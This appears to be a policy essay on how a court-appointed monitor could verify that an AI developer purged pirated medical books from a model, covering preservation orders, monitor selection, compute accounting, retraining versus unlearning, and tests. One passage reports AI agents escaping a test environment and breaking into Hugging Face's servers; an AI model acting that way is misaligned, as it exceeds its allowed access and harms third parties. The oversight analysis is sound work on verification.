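The order should require preservation before deletion. On the first day, the developer stops deleting anything connected with the model, including datasets, checkpoints, training logs and records of the model's answers. Within a week, it gives the court a list of these files with a hash of each. A court-appointed custodian keeps a sealed copy of the books and the original model until the monitorship ends, then destroys both. The publishers may dislike this, but the monitor needs both for its tests.

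Records of the model's answers are easy to overlook. In March 2026, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs from before it added a filter to stop its models from reproducing copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Tests of the filtered product could easily miss what those logs contain.

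Preservation makes it possible to check the four claims, but it does not establish any of them. The monitor still has to trust that nothing important disappeared before the order.

### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the monitor

Several governments have recently created or proposed outside checks on AI developers, and most let the developer choose who carries them out. The main exception is the European Union, where, since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

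The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can appoint outside experts after an open call, or directly from its scientific panel. It must consider any shared ownership or staff, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but cannot veto one. The Commission can dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt or who fails to protect secrets.

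From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their own published safety frameworks, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The developer hires the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year still has a reason to please the developer.

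Another proposal is to license private verifiers. Under the model Fathom promotes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government would set safety goals, licensed bodies would check whether AI systems met them, and companies would opt in. An earlier version of California's SB 813 offered participating companies some protection from liability (Axios, *Bill spotlight*, 2025). The governor approved the final bill on 9 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), along with a second bill that creates a state registry of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reported. A federal discussion draft would have large developers retain federally licensed verifiers.

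The most detailed proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It calls for outside experts with access to confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims, and it defines four levels of assurance. A level 1 audit takes a few weeks and relies heavily on the company's statements. Level 2 takes months and adds staff interviews, internal documents and samples of training logs. Level 3 involves years of continuous access, and level 4 is meant to detect deliberate deception even by a company with ample resources. Several of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators that could be hired to do these audits.

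| Arrangement | Who chooses the overseer | Who pays | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission evaluation | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission, on set grounds |
| Illinois audit | The developer | The developer | The developer can presumably hire someone else the next year |
| Licensed verifiers | The developer, from licensed bodies | Presumably the developer | The developer can presumably switch, and the government could withdraw a licence |
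| Brundage and colleagues | Usually the developer, on standard terms | Undecided, but not the developer at level 3 | Undecided, though an oversight body could withdraw accreditation |
| Monitor for the medical books | The judge | The developer, through the court | The judge |

Brundage and colleagues suggested that insurers, regulators or an industry levy could pay, but acknowledged little evidence on which would work best. In *AI Gatekeepers*, law professor Katja Langenbucher explained that the choice matters because new verification firms have little reputation to lose, which gives them an incentive to issue overly positive certificates. She recommended accreditation, independence rules and published methods.

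For the medical books, the judge should advertise the monitor's job, hear objections from the developer and the publishers, and then appoint someone. The developer should pay into a court account, and the judge should approve each bill. The monitor should not be allowed to own shares in the developer, because an inspector with a stake in the company it inspects, like Oracle at TikTok, has a reason to keep quiet about faults. The monitor's team should include engineers who have trained large models.

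Choosing the monitor well does not provide evidence for any of the four claims. The public still has to trust the monitor's competence, although the judge could have a second team repeat some of the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body might do the same.

### Access to storage, training logs and weights

The European rules are a good starting point for deciding what access the monitor should have. The Commission can demand a model's weights, source code and access to the computers that host it, up to "all levels of access granted to employees". It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did, which makes it harder to prepare the model for their tests.

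The rules do not name training data, though the list is open-ended. The European Commission can also evaluate a model under *Article 92* only to assess compliance with the AI Act when other information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It could arguably use this power to check a developer's public summary of training data, but not to enforce a court order about pirated books. The court should therefore name training data, storage systems, logs and computing records in its own order.

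The monitor starts with storage. The developer lists every system that might hold the books, and the monitor checks the list against cloud bills and equipment records to find any systems left out. The monitor then searches for the books' text and watches the developer delete any copies found. This is evidence that the files are gone from the systems searched, but the monitor still has to trust that no engineer or contractor has a private copy.

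Training logs and datasets could support training exclusion for a new model, but the logs might omit a secret training run. The monitor can look for one by comparing the hours the developer's chips ran with the hours recorded in the logs. A full training run of 333,000 chip-hours would be hard to hide at a company with 1,000 chips, because it would occupy all of them for about two weeks. At a company with 100,000 chips, the same run would take less than three and a half hours and could go unnoticed among small errors in the records.

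Brundage and colleagues call this kind of check compute accounting and place it mainly at the higher levels of assurance. Their example of a level 4 finding is that a company obeyed restrictions on training a model for dangerous capabilities. In January 2026 they judged level 3 very difficult to reach and level 4 infeasible. A monitor today could probably catch carelessness and clumsy lies but could not rule out determined deception.

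The monitor also records the hash of the weights file and confirms that customers get the same model, for example by comparing the model's answers with those from an ordinary customer account. If the developer withholds a log without good reason, the monitor should assume the worst, as Brundage and colleagues recommend when a company refuses access.

### Access to staff

Interviews can reveal things that storage searches miss, such as a copy on someone's own laptop. But employees have to feel safe talking to the monitor, and a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows why they might not.

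In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October OpenAI said that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust".

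OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason for the firings, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave no further details.

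Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. A letter from the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company.

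Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information it accuses the researchers of mishandling. Either way, an employee at another developer might now hesitate to give a monitor a training log. If OpenAI is right, employees need a secure way to pass on sensitive material, and if the researchers are right, employees need protection even when they are careful.

The court can provide both. Its order should let employees tell the monitor anything about the books, the model or its training through a secure channel that the monitor runs, and should bar the developer from punishing them for using it. The order should also require the developer to give the judge its reasons before dismissing anyone who worked on the training data. It would not protect an employee who sends the same material to a newspaper.

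Testimony can provide evidence about all four claims and is most useful for exposing a false one. But the monitor has to trust that the people who know about a hidden copy or training run will mention it.

### Retraining or unlearning

Developers seldom publish the full cost of a training run, so the costs below are rough estimates of chip time at $2 per chip-hour. The unlearning estimates assume the developer trains on 20 billion tokens, ten times the length of the books, because it also needs other text to preserve the model's general ability.

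| | Retraining from an audited corpus | Unlearning the existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Chip time for 8 billion weights | About $700,000, or a week on 2,000 chips | About $1,300, or 20 minutes on 2,000 chips |
| Chip time for 800 billion weights | About $70 million, or ten weeks on 20,000 chips | About $130,000, or three and a half hours on 20,000 chips |
| Disruption | The developer repeats later training and safety tests, and customers switch to a new model | Customers keep much the same model, though its other abilities may suffer |
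| What the monitor can support | Training exclusion | The developer applied a stated method, and the model passed stated tests |
| What remains on trust | Parts of training that the monitor did not repeat, and text that the old model wrote | That the method removes influence from a model of this kind |

Retraining provides much stronger proof if the monitor searches the new corpus before training starts and later repeats some of the training. Repeating 2% of the training would add about $14,000 for the smaller model or $1.4 million for the larger one. The developer must also identify which model produced any generated text in the corpus.

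Unlearning takes so little compute that the developer could try dozens of methods and report only the one that passed. It should therefore have to disclose every attempt.

For the model with 8 billion weights, the court should require retraining. For a model a hundred times larger, spending $70 million on retraining may be out of proportion to the harm, but the developer was probably going to train a successor anyway. The court could accept unlearning as a temporary fix, set a date for retiring the old model, and have the monitor follow the successor's training from the start. Leaving the books out of a run the developer had already planned would add little expense beyond the cost of checking it. Until the old model retires, the publishers would have to accept weaker evidence about it.

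Neither remedy would stop the model from recommending doses, so the developer would also have to filter out other medical text before retraining or suppress the capability afterwards.

### Tests before release

The monitor should write down the tests and the pass marks before seeing the new model, and file them with the judge under seal. This prevents the monitor from adjusting the standard to fit the results. The developer must not keep the test questions or train on them.

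To check whether the capability was removed, the monitor tests the model with its safeguards switched off, has pharmacists try to get doses from it, and counts refusals separately from failures. If the developer chose unlearning, the monitor also tests whether the model recites the books more than similar books it wasn't trained on.

If the monitor tries to elicit the capability and fails, that is evidence of capability removal only for the kinds of question the monitor tried, and the monitor has to assume that the model's answers showed its full ability. The recitation tests are even weaker evidence of influence removal.

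### The public report

Illinois lets the developer decide what to redact from its audit report, on limited grounds such as trade secrets and public safety. The developer sends the redacted version to the state and publishes it with a summary. It must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, but DLA Piper found no explicit right for any state body to see it. The state may therefore have no easy way to tell whether the developer redacted a passage just because it was embarrassing.

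For the medical books, the monitor should send the full report to the judge. The developer can correct factual errors and propose redactions, but the judge decides which redactions to allow, with the monitor's advice on whether each is reasonable. Brundage and colleagues report that METR has done something similar for Anthropic, reading the unredacted version of a safety document and then commenting publicly on the redactions.

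Langenbucher warned that the public may assume an AI certificate covers more than it does. The monitor should therefore not announce in the report that the developer "removed" the books, but give a separate finding for each claim, with the dates, the systems searched, the hash of the model and the assumptions made. Publishing the report lets other experts find mistakes in the work, but it adds no evidence for any claim, and the experts still have to trust the monitor about the parts they cannot see.

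### Checks on later models

The monitor's findings apply to one weights file, and the developer may change that file within weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose that certificates lapse automatically when something important changes. The court's order would require a new check before each new version is released, with a short check for a small update and a full one for a newly trained model.

Much of this can be automated. The developer installs software that compares all incoming training data with hashes of passages from the books and sends the results to the monitor. If the developer buys a collection of web text that contains the same books, the software flags it before training starts.

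The monitorship should end after two newly trained models have passed, not on a fixed date. Because violations seem to return after monitors leave, the software should keep running for several more years, and an inspector should occasionally visit unannounced. These checks provide evidence of training exclusion for each model whose data went through the software, and repeated dose tests provide limited evidence of capability removal. The court still has to trust that the developer did not train a model on data that bypassed the software.

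### Trade secrets, security, cost and experts

A developer's data and training methods are among its most valuable secrets, so it could reasonably object to a monitor seeing them. But the monitor mostly needs to report matches, counts and hashes, which reveal little about how to build a good model. Companies already show secrets to potential buyers through "clean teams", people who see confidential information but take no part in decisions where they could misuse it. A monitor who works for several developers is a harder problem, because they could carry ideas between them. The court should ban the monitor's team from working for competitors for a year or two.

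Security is a good reason not to let the monitor take away a copy of the weights, since every copy is another target for thieves. The monitor can instead work on an isolated computer at the developer's offices, with the developer's logging switched off. Special hardware may eventually keep the weights secret from the monitor and the tests secret from the developer. OpenMined, which makes software for this purpose, has tried this approach with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

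Brundage and colleagues estimated, "with very high uncertainty", that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Even several years of audits at the higher levels could cost less than a typical corporate monitorship. A small company that could not afford the audits could destroy the model instead.

The most serious objection is that there are too few experts. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of leading models, with perhaps 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. The Commission's own evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Many of the experts also own shares in AI companies.

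Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics as auditors and giving recent company employees narrow technical roles instead of letting them lead. Checking compliance with a training restriction also requires fewer rare specialists than a general safety audit. Data engineers and forensic investigators can search storage and compare computing bills, so the monitor needs AI specialists mainly to repeat parts of the training and test the model. Courts could probably staff a handful of such monitorships now, but not one for every developer that faces a copyright suit.
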